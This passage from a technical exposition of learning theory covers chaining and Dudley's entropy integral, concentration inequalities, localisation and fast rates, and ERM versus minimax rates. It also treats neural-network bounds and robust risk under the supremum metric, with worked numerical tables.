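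- *Number of corrections.* Although F may be infinite, the correction at level j depends only on the pair of cover members, and there are at most Nⱼ Nⱼ₋₁ ≤ Nⱼ² such pairs.
- *Largest correction.* The finite-maximum lemma with variance proxy (3rⱼ)²/n gives an expected maximum of at most (3rⱼ/√n) √(2 log Nⱼ²) = 6 rⱼ √(log Nⱼ) / √n.
- *Remainder.* X(f − π_J f) is at most r_J, which tends to zero as J grows.

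The first correction already satisfies these bounds, and X(g₀) contributes nothing on average. What remains is to turn the sum into an integral. The interval from rⱼ₊₁ to rⱼ has length rⱼ/2, and throughout it N(F, u) is at least Nⱼ, because covering numbers grow as u shrinks. Hence

6 rⱼ √(log Nⱼ) ≤ 12 ∫ √(log N(F, u)) du, over u from rⱼ₊₁ to rⱼ.

Summing over the levels gives Rad(F) ≤ 12 C(F)/√n, and symmetrisation doubles this bound to 24 C(F)/√n. *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (2015) gives the same argument in the supremum metric, with the same step sizes and count of pairs.

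For the forester's curves that start at height 0, r is 1 and the cover at scale 2^(−j) has exactly 2^(2ʲ − 1) members. The contributions to √n · Rad(F) are as follows.

| Scale rⱼ | Functions in the cover | Largest possible correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
| 1/8 | 128 | 0.375 | 1.65 |
| 1/16 | 32,768 | 0.188 | 1.21 |
| 1/32 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 0.094 | 0.87 |
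| All finer scales | | | 2.12 |

The number of functions grows rapidly, but the bound depends only on the square root of its logarithm, which grows more slowly than the corrections shrink. The total is 10.5, so the expected excess risk is at most 21/√n. This is smaller than the single-cover bound beyond about 15,500 samples. With a million samples, the chaining bound is 0.021, compared with 0.042 for a single cover.

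### The constant 12 and ways to lower it

The constant 12 is the product of 3 from the distance between neighbouring approximations, 2 from counting pairs in the finite-maximum lemma, and 2 from replacing rectangles by the area under the curve. These factors depend on the proof; Hur gets 16 by starting from a finite cover and accounting for one extra step.

In *AI4SLT* (2026), Zhang, Lee and Liu choose the approximations from finest to coarsest, taking each coarse approximation to be the cover member nearest to the fine approximation rather than to f itself. Each fine approximation then has only one coarse partner, so there are at most Nⱼ corrections instead of Nⱼ². This lowers the constant in the argument above from 12 to 6√2, or about 8.5. Their theorem still has the constant 12√2, about 17, for a subgaussian process with variance proxy equal to squared distance. This is because they keep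 the centres of each net inside the set and bound the size of the net by the covering number at half the radius, which doubles the constant.

The doubling from symmetrisation can also be avoided in the supremum metric. For two functions f and g, the random part of the difference in their losses lies in an interval of length at most 2‖f − g‖. By Hoeffding's lemma, a centred variable in an interval of length ℓ is subgaussian with variance proxy ℓ²/4. The increments of R(P, f) − R(Pₙ, f) therefore have variance proxy ‖f − g‖²/n, the same as those of the random-sign process. Chaining this process directly gives an expected excess risk of at most 12 C(F)/√n.

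The factor of 2 from symmetrisation is worthwhile when covers compare functions only at the sampled points. For thresholds on the real line, C(F) = ∞, but a threshold can split a sample of n points in at most n + 1 ways. Hur uses the sample-based distance to show that the expected largest deviation is at most a constant times √(v/n) for any class of zero-one functions with finite VC dimension v, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lee and Raginsky keep the 24 in their bounds, although they measure covers in the supremum metric.

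Two groups have checked this theory in the proof assistant Lean, which verifies every step of a proof by computer. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, verified symmetrisation, the concentration inequality used below, and chaining in the sample-based distance. Their version stops at a chosen scale ε. It bounds the Rademacher complexity on a given sample by

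4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(u)) du, over u from ε to c/2,

where N(u) is the covering number in the sample-based distance and c is an upper limit on the size of the functions on the sample. Stopping early keeps the bound finite when the full integral is not.

The supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable, so its expectation may be undefined. Textbooks tend to pass over this problem, but the formal proofs resolve it. Sonoda and colleagues replace the supremum with one over a countable dense subset of the class, which requires continuity assumptions. These assumptions hold automatically in the supremum metric, because finite covers at every scale supply a countable dense subset, and changing f by u changes each of its two risks by at most u.

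Zhang and colleagues wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean with an AI agent that filled in proofs under human direction. They caught three false statements that the agent had missed in several rounds of checking. One bounded the area under a non-monotone curve from above by the area of a rectangle. The same comparison is valid in the chaining proof only because N(F, u) never increases with u.

### From the average sample to nearly every sample

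A bound on the expected excess risk still allows the excess risk to be large on some samples. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality bounds the probability of such samples. If a quantity depends on n independent inputs, and changing any one of them changes it by at most c, then it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Let G be the largest value of R(P, f) − R(Pₙ, f) over the class. Replacing one data point changes each empirical risk by at most M/n, so it changes G by at most M/n, however rich the class is. The probability that G exceeds its mean by at least t is therefore at most exp(−2nt²/M²), the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function. This follows by revealing the data points one at a time and tracking the conditional mean of G. Given the earlier points, the change in that mean from each new point lies in an interval of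 length at most M/n, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to each change in turn.

Allow G a failure probability of δ/2, and allow the same for the sample's unfairness to f*, which Hoeffding's inequality controls. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ 24 C(F)/√n + M √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* prove a similar bound for the zero-one loss, with 4 Rad(F) where this argument has 2 Rad(F). They bound the difference between the empirical and true risk of f* by a second supremum over the whole class, which is unnecessary because f* is a fixed function.

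The class affects only the first term, and the confidence level affects only the second. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the second term by less than 2.

### A class with ten parameters

Take again losses with Lipschitz constant L in d parameters from a ball of radius W. Write D = LW, which is the most by which any loss can differ from the loss at the centre of the ball. The volume argument gives N(F, u) ≤ (1 + 2D/u)^d, and one function suffices for u ≥ D. For u below D, 1 + 2D/u is at most 3D/u, so

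C(F) ≤ √d ∫ √(log(3D/u)) du, over u from 0 to D.

The average of log(3D/u) over this range is 1 + log 3, or about 2.10. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the integral is at most 1.45 D. Rounding up gives C(F) ≤ 1.5 D√d.

The ten-feature linear classifiers with hinge loss have d = 10, and D = 1 because their weights and inputs have length at most 1. The expected excess risk is at most 24 × 1.5 × √10/√n, or about 114/√n. This bound falls to 0.1 at n = 1,296,000. At that sample size, the high-probability term, with M = 2 and δ = 0.05, adds only about 0.005.

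A single cover needs far fewer samples than chaining here. With symmetrisation, it bounds the expected excess risk by 2u + 2√(20 log(1 + 2/u)/n), which at u = 0.004 falls to 0.1 with about 59,000 samples. The chaining bound is eventually smaller because it has no logarithm, but its constant is so much larger that with these numbers this happens only beyond 10¹³⁰ samples. Removing the logarithm is therefore only a theoretical gain for a class with few parameters, but chaining does give a better bound at ordinary sample sizes for the forester's curves, where a single cover loses a power of n.

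Both bounds are still much too large for these classifiers. The supremum of w·v over weight vectors w of length at most 1 is the length of v, so the Rademacher complexity of the linear scores is the expected length of (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. The cross terms in the expected squared length average to zero because the signs are independent, so the expected length is at most 1/√n. Sonoda and colleagues include this calculation among their verified examples. Applying a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 to the scores does not increase the complexity, so the expected excess risk is at most 2/√n.

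| Argument | Samples for an expected excess risk of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Entropy integral, with symmetrisation | 1,296,000 |
| Entropy integral, chained directly | 324,000 |
| Single cover, with symmetrisation | 59,000 |
| Single cover, used directly | 15,000 |
| Direct calculation for linear scores | 400 |

The entropy bounds grow as √d, whereas the direct calculation does not involve the number of features. This gap comes from the supremum metric rather than from chaining. A Gaussian process on the unit ball whose increments match the metric has an expected maximum of about √d, so the entropy integral is right for that metric up to a constant. The metric is pessimistic because it compares each pair of weight vectors at the input where they disagree most, and this input differs from pair to pair. No single sample of inputs of length 1 can be the worst case for all ten directions at once.

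### When the integral overshoots

Even with the right metric, Dudley's integral can exceed the expected maximum by more than a constant factor. At each scale it counts the contribution of the function that the cover approximates worst, which may be a different function at different scales. Generic chaining adds up each function's contributions over all scales and then takes the largest total.

To compare the two, allow a set Tₛ of at most 2^(2ˢ) approximating functions at level s, with one function at level 0, and write d(f, Tₛ) for the distance from f to the nearest of them. Up to constants, and with the best choice of sets,

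- Dudley's integral is Σ 2^(s/2) sup d(f, Tₛ), with a separate supremum at each level;
- the generic chaining bound is sup Σ 2^(s/2) d(f, Tₛ), with one supremum outside the sum.

The second is never larger than the first. *A Uniform Bound on the Operator Norm of Sub-Gaussian Random Matrices* (2019) proves the corresponding inequality between Talagrand's functional, the generic chaining quantity, and the entropy integral, and states the resulting bound for every subgaussian process. For Gaussian processes, Talagrand also proved that the expected maximum is at least a constant times the functional, so no other bound based on the distances alone can improve on it by more than a constant factor. As *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) recounts, Fernique had conjectured around 1974 that a refinement of Dudley's approach might characterise when a Gaussian process is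 bounded. Talagrand first worked with Fernique's objects, called majorising measures, and around 2000 replaced them with the combinatorial form given here.

Ellipsoids are the classical case in which Dudley's integral is not tight. An ellipsoid is the set of sequences t with Σ (t_k/b_k)² ≤ 1, where the half-axes b_k decrease. On this set, the Gaussian process Σ t_k g_k, with independent standard normal g_k, has maximum √(Σ b_k² g_k²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The mean of this maximum is at most √(Σ b_k²). We group the axes into blocks that double in length and set aₛ = 2^(s/2) b_k at k = 2ˢ. Up to constants, the mean is √(Σ aₛ²) and Dudley's integral is Σ aₛ.

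*Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) gives a family of half-axes for which the process is bounded but Dudley's integral is infinite. For ordinary ellipsoids, the half-axes are b_k = 1/(√k log k), starting from k = 2, which makes aₛ proportional to 1/s. The process is bounded because the sum of 1/s² converges, while Dudley's integral is infinite because the sum of 1/s diverges. A sequence in the ellipsoid that is far from its approximations at one level uses up much of the ellipsoid's constraint on that block of axes, so it cannot be equally far at the other levels. Dudley's bound does not account for this. Ellipsoids are common in learning. For example, a ball of functions in a kernel space is an ellipsoid when distance is the root-mean-square difference.

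Dudley's bound is only modestly loose when there are finitely many scales. With K axes there are about log₂ K blocks, and a sum of that many terms is at most √(log₂ K) times the square root of the sum of their squares. For a million axes that factor is 4.5. *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012) finds a larger loss, a redundant factor of log n, for n-dimensional vectors whose absolute entries sum to at most a fixed amount. For cubes, Dudley's inequality is sharp, according to *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016).

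Sudakov's lower bound limits how far Dudley's integral can exceed the expected maximum of a Gaussian process. At every scale u, it shows that u √(log N(u)) is at most a constant times the expected maximum. The same bound holds for the part of the integral between u and 2u, so the whole integral exceeds the expected maximum by at most a constant factor times the number of halvings of scale that contribute. The set of vectors with a bounded sum of absolute values comes close to this limit, because all of the roughly ½ log₂ n halvings between 1 and 1/√n contribute about equally.

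## How does the rate depend on the size of the function class?

The bound 24 C(F)/√n is useful only if the entropy integral is finite. If log N(F, u) ≤ A u^(−a), the integrand is at most of order u^(−a/2) near zero, so the integral is finite when a < 2 but can be infinite when a ≥ 2. An exponent below 2 also makes the class Donsker, meaning that a central limit theorem holds for all its functions at once. For richer classes, chaining still gives a bound if it stops before the finest scales.

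### Stopping the chain early

In the chaining proof, some function lies within distance r of the whole class, and the radii rⱼ = r/2ʲ shrink to zero. Suppose the chain stops at level J. The leftover f − π_J f is then at most r_J at every sampled point, so it adds at most r_J to the Rademacher complexity. Choosing J so that r_J is below 4ε gives, for any ε up to r,

Rad(F) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(F, u)) du, over u from ε to r.

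This is the supremum-metric form of the bound that Sonoda and colleagues verified. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov, 2013) derives rates from the sample-based form. Symmetrisation bounds the expected excess risk by twice the right-hand side, and the best ε depends on the entropy exponent.

- For a below 2, take ε = 0. The expected excess risk is at most 48 √A r^(1−a/2) / ((2 − a)√n).
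- For a = 2, take ε = r/√n. The integral is √A log(r/ε), and the bound is (8r + 12 √A log n)/√n.
- For a above 2, take ε = (A/n)^(1/a), provided this is at most r. The bound is (8 + 48/(a − 2)) (A/n)^(1/a).

The exponent a affects only the constant when a < 2 and determines the rate when a > 2. The constant grows without limit as a approaches 2 from below. The cut-off ε = (A/n)^(1/a) is the scale at which the bound on the metric entropy equals n. A class with this much entropy at scale ε can contain a function with values of about ±ε matching each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns on the sample, so it can fit pure noise at that scale.

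Functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on a d-dimensional cube have a = d, which gives one case below the threshold, one at it and one above it. The table omits constants.

| Inputs d | Rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Increase in n that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | 0.014 | about 5 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 0.25 | 1,024 times |

### The slow rate for Lipschitz functions is real

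The upper bound of n^(−1/10) is not an artefact of the proof. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the largest gap between empirical and true averages over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 equals the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between Pₙ and P, which is the least average distance that mass must move to turn the sample into the population. If P is uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions, the mass of 1/n at each sampled point must spread over a region of volume 1/n, which is about n^(−1/d) wide.

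An explicit function makes this exact. Measure distance on the unit cube by the largest difference in any coordinate, and let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sampled point. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals 0 on the whole sample. The points with g(x) ≤ t lie in n small cubes of side 2t, whose total volume is at most n(2t)^d. Integrating the probability that g exceeds t gives

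R(P, g) − R(Pₙ, g) ≥ (d / (2(d + 1))) n^(−1/d),

for every possible sample. With ten inputs and a million points, the gap is at least 0.114.

The same function g shows that an empirical minimiser can be this bad. Let the loss class consist of all functions on the cube with Lipschitz constant 1 and values in [0, 1]. The zero function has zero risk, and g has zero empirical risk, so ERM may return g, whose excess risk is at least 0.114. For a general bounded loss, no argument that uses only the entropy can improve on n^(−1/a) for ERM.

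In one dimension the function g gives only 1/(4n), but the rate n^(−1/2) is still correct, because the average of even a single fixed function fluctuates by an amount of that order. In two dimensions, Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády proved in 1984 that the distance for the uniform distribution is of order √(log n / n), so the entropy integral is too large by a factor of √(log n).

### The variance condition

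The bounds so far protect against the worst function in the class, including functions that ERM would almost never choose. What decides whether ERM prefers f to f* is the difference f − f* on the sample, whose average has a standard deviation of √(Var(f − f*)/n). If functions with a small excess risk also have losses close to those of f*, the sample compares them with f* much more precisely than it measures either risk. The variance condition, also called the Bernstein condition, makes this a requirement:

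Var(f − f*) ≤ v (R(P, f) − R(P, f*)) for every f in F and some constant v.

Squared loss satisfies this condition if the best predictor is the true regression function, the mean outcome at each x. Let h be a predictor and h* the regression function, with all values and outcomes in [0, 1]. The difference in their losses is (h* − h)(2y − h − h*), and the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value. The variance is therefore at most 4 times the mean of (h − h*)². That mean equals the excess risk, so v = 4. If the regression function lies outside the class, v = 4 also works if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

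Without convexity the condition can fail. Suppose the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + 1/(2√n) and 0 otherwise. The prediction 1 is better by 1/√n, but the difference in losses has a variance close to 1, so v would have to be about √n. The average difference on the sample has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so ERM picks the wrong constant about 16% of the time and its expected excess risk is of order n^(−1/2). The prediction ½ beats both constants by a wide margin, but ERM cannot return it. Rakhlin and colleagues note that no method that returns a member of a finite class can avoid this slow rate in general.

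When the condition holds, the calculation for a finite class with N members changes. Bernstein's inequality refines Hoeffding's by using the variance. Write E for the excess risk of f̂ and t for log(N/δ). The empirical excess risk of f̂ is never positive, so with probability at least 1 − δ

E ≤ √(2vEt/n) + 2Mt/(3n).

The square root is at most E/2 + vt/n, and therefore

E ≤ 2 (v + 2M/3) log(N/δ) / n.

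E appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n, so doubling the sample size halves the bound. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 samples, δ = 0.05, M = 1 and v = 4, the bound is 0.0092, compared with 0.045 from Hoeffding's inequality.

### Localisation and the fixed-point equation

For an infinite class, the same idea works if the analysis is confined to functions near f*. This technique is called localisation, and Ohn and Kim present it as an iteration in *Toward fast rates*. Let F(δ) be the set of functions in F with excess risk at most δ, and let U(δ) be a high-probability bound on how far the sample estimate of excess risk relative to f* can fall below the true value for any function in F(δ).

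1. Every function has excess risk at most M, so f̂ lies in F(M).
2. The bound for that set shows that the excess risk of f̂ is at most δ₂ = U(M), so f̂ lies in F(δ₂).
3. The bound for the smaller set gives δ₃ = U(δ₂), and so on.

The sequence of bounds converges to the fixed point, the solution of δ = U(δ). For example, if U(δ) = √(δ/n) and n = 10,000, starting from 1 gives bounds of 0.01, 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.00018, which converge to 1/n = 0.0001. Each round may fail with some probability. Ohn and Kim halve the target at each step, so they need only about log₂(2M/δ) rounds to reach a final accuracy δ.

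McDiarmid's inequality is too crude here because it allows a fluctuation of order M/√n even for functions that barely differ from f*. Talagrand's inequality replaces M in this bound with the largest standard deviation in the set and adds a term of order M/n. Under the variance condition, the largest standard deviation in F(δ) is at most √(vδ), which shrinks with δ.

The entropy integral shrinks too. Chaining can start from radius √(vδ) instead of r, so for a below 2 the main term of U(δ) is, up to a constant,

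(1/√n) ∫ √A u^(−a/2) du over u from 0 to √(vδ), which is proportional to √(A/n) (vδ)^((2−a)/4).

Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

δ proportional to v^((2−a)/(2+a)) (A/n)^(2/(2+a)).

The rate n^(−2/(2+a)) is nearly 1/n for small a and slows to n^(−1/2) as a approaches 2. For the forester's curves with Lipschitz constant 1 and squared error, a is 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3). With 10,000 districts, that is 0.0022 ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for n^(−1/2).

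Distance in this calculation means root-mean-square difference under P, because a function with small excess risk may still differ greatly from f* at rare points. The supremum metric is still useful because a cover in that metric is also a cover in root-mean-square distance. It also helps control the extra term in Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the largest difference between neighbouring approximations. Ohn and Kim bound this term by 6/n times the integral of the supremum-metric entropy, truncated near zero. For a < 2, the term is no larger than the main one.

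For kernel classes, Ohn and Kim use the eigenvalues of the kernel instead of the entropy. The eigenvalues of the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1] fall like 1/j², and the rate is again n^(−2/3). The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel in one dimension fall faster than exponentially, and the rate is (log n)/n. Using eigenvalues avoids the very large constant in the supremum-metric bound for Gaussian kernels.

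Weaker variance conditions, in which the excess risk on the right-hand side is raised to a power κ between 0 and 1, give rates between the slow and fast ones. The hinge loss need not satisfy any variance condition, but it does if few inputs have a label that is close to a coin toss. Specifically, if the chance that the label probability lies within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α, then κ = α/(α + 1). For a class with few parameters, the rate is then n^(−(α+1)/(α+2)) up to logarithms, which is n^(−1/2) when α = 0 and approaches 1/n as α grows.

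### Parametric classes

A class with d bounded parameters has log N(F, u) of at most d log(3D/u) for u below D. The finite-class bound at scale u = 1/n, plus a rounding error of order 1/n, gives an excess risk of order

d log n / n

under the variance condition. A single cover is enough here, because rounding costs no more than the sampling error.

Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is a class of functions that equal ¾ on at most d points of a countable set and 0 elsewhere. For every method, there is a function in the class on which the method's squared error is at least a constant times (d/n) log(en/d), with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. For a convex set of linear combinations of d fixed functions, they cite a result of Koltchinskii that gives d/n without the logarithm.

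The variance condition matters at least as much as the number of parameters. With no assumption on the distribution, the rate for classification with a class of VC dimension V is only √(V/n), and Massart and Nédélec recall that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when V is between 2 and n.

### Neural networks

For ReLU networks with S parameters, H hidden units and G orderings of those units, Deng and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. Their Proposition 14(b) assumes that the losses lie in [0, M], have Lipschitz constant L in the prediction and satisfy the variance condition. Once n is at least 1/(2BL), where B bounds the weights, the expected excess risk of the empirical minimiser is at most

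3/n + (2(v + 2M/3)/n) ((S − H) log(Ln) + log C₊ − log G + 1).

Here C₊ is the constant in their covering bound, N ≤ (C₊/G) u^(−(S−H)). The factor 2(v + 2M/3) comes from the finite-class bound above, and (S − H) log(Ln) is, up to constants, the metric entropy of the networks at scale 1/(Ln).

Proposition 14 also gives lower bounds. For squared loss, every method has an expected excess risk of at least a constant times 1/n for some distribution, so the dependence on n is correct up to the logarithm. For absolute loss, where the variance condition need not hold, the corresponding lower bound is a constant times 1/√n. Neither bound depends on the size of the network, but part (c) gives one that does. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance ς², the worst-case squared error of any method is asymptotically at least ς²(S − H)/n, provided the inputs have a positive density on a domain that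 contains a small cube (or a small ball, for fully connected networks).

The variance condition is a real restriction for networks, because a weighted average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. With squared loss the condition holds if some network in the class equals the regression function, but it can fail otherwise, as it did for the two constants. Gaussian noise also violates the assumption of bounded losses. Corollary 15 of Deng and colleagues handles both problems for least squares. Suppose the outcomes are h₀(x) plus Gaussian noise, with |h₀| at most M, M at least 1 and B at least 1, and let ĥ be the least-squares fit among the networks bounded by M. For n at least 3ς, the expected squared error of ĥ is at most

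4 · (smallest squared error in the class) + (72 max(ς, M)²/n) ((S − H) log(n/ς) + log C₊ − log G + 6).

The inequality multiplies the approximation error by 4 instead of assuming a variance condition, so it bounds the excess risk only if the approximation error is small.

The corollary uses an oracle inequality that Schmidt-Hieber published in 2020. The inequality bounds the error of a least-squares fit by 4 times the sum of the approximation error, a term of order M² log N(H, u)/n and a rounding error of order Mu. The proof is similar to the calculation for E. Let D be the root-mean-square distance on the sample between ĥ and h₀, and suppose for simplicity that h₀ is in the class. Since ĥ fits the data at least as well as h₀, D² is at most twice the average product of the noise and ĥ − h₀. For any fixed predictor in place of ĥ, that average divided by the predictor's distance from h₀ is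 normal with standard deviation ς/√n. The largest of N such variables is about ς√(2 log N / n), so D² is at most about 2ςD√(2 log N / n). Dividing by D and squaring shows that D² is at most of order ς² log N / n. Bernstein's inequality then converts distance on the sample into distance under P.

The constants in Corollary 15 are large. For a network with one input, one hidden layer of 128 units, B = 1 and ς = M = 1, S is 385 and S − H is 257. Excluding the approximation error, the bound falls to 0.1 at about 4.3 million samples. Without the savings from reordering and rescaling, reaching 0.1 would take about 7.2 million. The asymptotic lower bound, 257/n, equals 0.1 at 2,570 samples.

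Corollary 15 also gives rates for smooth functions, because the network can grow with the sample. Approximating functions of smoothness s in d dimensions to accuracy u takes about u^(−d/s) parameters, up to logarithms. The approximation error is then u² and the estimation error about u^(−d/s)/n. Balancing the two gives the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Deng and colleagues obtain this rate with n replaced by n/log³ n and with weights that stay bounded as n grows. Since a = d/s for smooth functions, the rate is n^(−2/(2+a)), which is the formula localisation gave for a below 2, but here it holds for every a.

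*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhu, 2026) applies the same balance to models that generate data by reversing a process that adds noise. ERM over ReLU networks learns the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy density, and the excess risk equals a weighted squared error of the learned score. If the data and the conditioning variable have D dimensions in total and the density has smoothness β, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and generated distributions is of order n^(−2β/(D+2β)), up to logarithms.

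### The gap above exponent 2

When ERM searches the whole smooth class instead of a network of chosen size, localisation stops helping at a = 2. Above 2, nearly all the area of the truncated integral from ε to √(vδ) comes from the lower end, so starting the chain at a smaller radius changes almost nothing, and the bound stays at (A/n)^(1/a) even under the variance condition. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2025) proves these rates for least squares, up to logarithms, for a both below and above 2. It also extends them to generalised linear models and to classes that do not contain the true function, with an added approximation error.

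Other methods can do better. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over the class. Yang and Barron showed in 1999 that for regression with Gaussian noise, and under mild conditions, it is ε², where ε solves

log N(ε) = nε²

with covering numbers in root-mean-square distance. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, use this equation as their benchmark. If the entropy is of order ε^(−a), the solution is ε² = n^(−2/(2+a)) for every a.

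| Exponent a | ERM, general bounded loss | ERM, squared loss with variance condition | Minimax, squared loss, true function in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/(2+a)) | n^(−2/(2+a)) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | n^(−1/2) log n | n^(−1/2) |
| Above 2 | n^(−1/a) | n^(−1/a) | n^(−2/(2+a)) |

For a = 10, the rates in the last row are n^(−1/10) for ERM and n^(−1/6) for minimax. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires ten billion samples at the ERM rate and one million at the minimax rate.

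One method reaches the minimax rate by combining the centres of an ε-cover, with weights chosen on fresh data. Choosing the weights adds about log N(ε)/n to the error. If the true function is in the class, the nearest centre has a squared error of at most ε². Balancing these two terms gives Yang and Barron's equation, ε² ≈ log N(ε)/n. The method never searches among functions at scales finer than ε, so it cannot use them to fit the noise.

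### Birgé and Massart's example

Birgé and Massart (1993), in *Rates of convergence for minimum contrast estimators*, showed that the gap is real for some classes and not just a weakness of the proof. Han (2019), in *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions*, describes their class as a variant of the functions on [0, 1] with smoothness below ½, so a is above 2. ERM over this class converges at the slow rate n^(−1/a), up to logarithmic factors.

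A simpler class, which changes with n, shows how this can happen. Suppose the true function is zero and the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. Let the class contain the zero function and, for one small constant r, every function r + w, where w is a wiggle of smoothness 1/a and height at most ε = n^(−1/a). Such a wiggle can change sign about n times, so it can match the sign of the noise at a fixed fraction of the sampled points. This lowers the average squared error on the sample by some constant c times ε, whereas moving from 0 to r raises it by only about r². If r² is less than cε, ERM picks a wiggly function near r over the true function. Its squared error relative to the true function is then about r², which can be as large as a constant times n^(−1/a). The wiggles contribute only ε² to this error. The rest comes from r, which ERM picks because the class contains wiggly functions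 around r but not around zero.

In this example ERM returns a function near r on almost every sample, so the error is almost entirely bias, the distance between the average fit and the truth. Kur and colleagues prove that for convex classes in general, with Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, the variance of the least-squares fit is at most a constant times the minimax rate, so if ERM is worse than minimax, the cause must be bias. They also show that every function whose empirical loss exceeds the minimum by at most about the minimax rate lies close to the average fit, so ERM is stable even where it is inaccurate.

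By a 2014 theorem of Chatterjee, for any method other than least-squares ERM, there is some true function in a convex class for which ERM is at least as accurate, up to a constant factor. One proof by other authors gave a factor of 165,000, and a later one by Kur and colleagues reduces it to the order of 1,000. However, according to *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021), ERM cannot learn even the easiest function in a convex class with a above 2 at the parametric rate. Over convex Lipschitz functions, for which a = d/2, ERM can reach this rate up to logarithmic factors for some functions, but only when d is at most 4.

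### When the true function is outside the class

The minimax rate in the last column of the table assumes that the regression function belongs to the class. Rakhlin and colleagues compare it with the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case excess risk when the regression function can be anything. For a below 2, the two have the same rate, n^(−2/(2+a)), even for classes that are not convex. ERM is only guaranteed n^(−1/2) on such classes, so they use a method in three steps, each with its own part of the data:

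1. Build a cover from the first part and divide the class into cells around its centres.
2. Run ERM within each cell on the second part.
3. Combine the resulting functions with weights chosen on the third part.

The second step is necessary when the truth lies outside the class. The excess risk of the nearest centre is then of order ε rather than ε², so combining the centres alone gives only the rate n^(−1/(1+a)).

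For a above 2, the three-step method has an excess risk of at most order n^(−1/a), the same as ERM. Rakhlin and colleagues give an example of a class for which no method can do better than n^(−1/(a−1)). This is slower than n^(−2/(2+a)) only when a is above 4, so for a between 2 and 4 their lower bound doesn't show that the two problems have different rates. They also remark that n^(−1/a) is a lower bound for any method that must return a member of the class.

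The transition between the two problems is gradual. Let Δ² be the squared distance from the regression function to the class. The excess risk of the three-step method is of order n^(−2/(2+a)) when Δ² is below this rate, of order Δ² in an intermediate range, and of order n^(−1/a) once Δ² exceeds n^(−1/a). With a = 10 and a million samples, the intermediate range runs from 0.1 to about 0.25.

### Rich classes for which ERM is still optimal

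Birgé and Massart's example made many statisticians suspect ERM over any class with a above 2. Han shows that the suspicion is wrong for classes built from sets. Two indicator functions differ by either 0 or 1 at each point, so if their root-mean-square distance is ε, they differ on a fraction ε² of the population. Unlike the wiggles above, they cannot each match the noise a little at every point. Stopping the chain at scale ε therefore costs about ε² instead of ε. For a above 2, balancing

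ε² against n^(−1/2) ε^(1−a/2)

gives ε² = n^(−2/(2+a)), the minimax rate. Han uses this argument for image and edge estimation, binary classification, density estimation under a shape constraint, and regression with functions that increase in every input.

The increasing functions are an example of a class whose structure improves the rate. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their entropy exponent in root-mean-square distance is 2(d − 1). For d = 3 the exponent is 4, so the general bound for ERM is n^(−1/4), but least squares achieves n^(−1/3) up to logarithms. These functions include thresholds, so their supremum-metric covering numbers are infinite at small scales and the bounds in the supremum metric don't apply. Ding and colleagues extend Han's result for least squares to classes of unbounded functions, provided that the inputs and the noise have light tails.

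## Why measure distance by the supremum when the test distribution may differ?

For ordinary risk, the supremum metric is stricter than necessary, and root-mean-square distance under P often gives better bounds. But when the test data may not come from P, the learner minimises a robust risk, which is either the largest risk over a specified set of altered distributions or the average of the largest loss over altered versions of each input. Two losses that are close under P may be far apart on the altered data.

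### One inequality for every set of distributions

Take any set of distributions on the domain. For any two losses f and g,

|sup R(Q, f) − sup R(Q, g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖,

with both suprema over all Q in the set. The proof takes two lines. For each Q, the difference R(Q, f) − R(Q, g) is the average of f − g under Q, so R(Q, f) is at most ‖f − g‖ plus the largest risk of g over the set. That upper bound is the same for every Q, so it also holds for the largest risk of f, and exchanging f and g gives the other direction.

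The same argument works for perturbed inputs. Suppose each data point z has a set of permitted alternatives, and let f⁺(z) be the largest value of f on that set. Since f and g differ by at most ‖f − g‖ at every alternative, f⁺(z) and g⁺(z) also differ by at most ‖f − g‖ at every z. The proof holds however the alternatives are chosen. They may be images within a small distance of a photograph. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, take them to be paraphrases whose embeddings under a reference model lie close to that of the original sentence.

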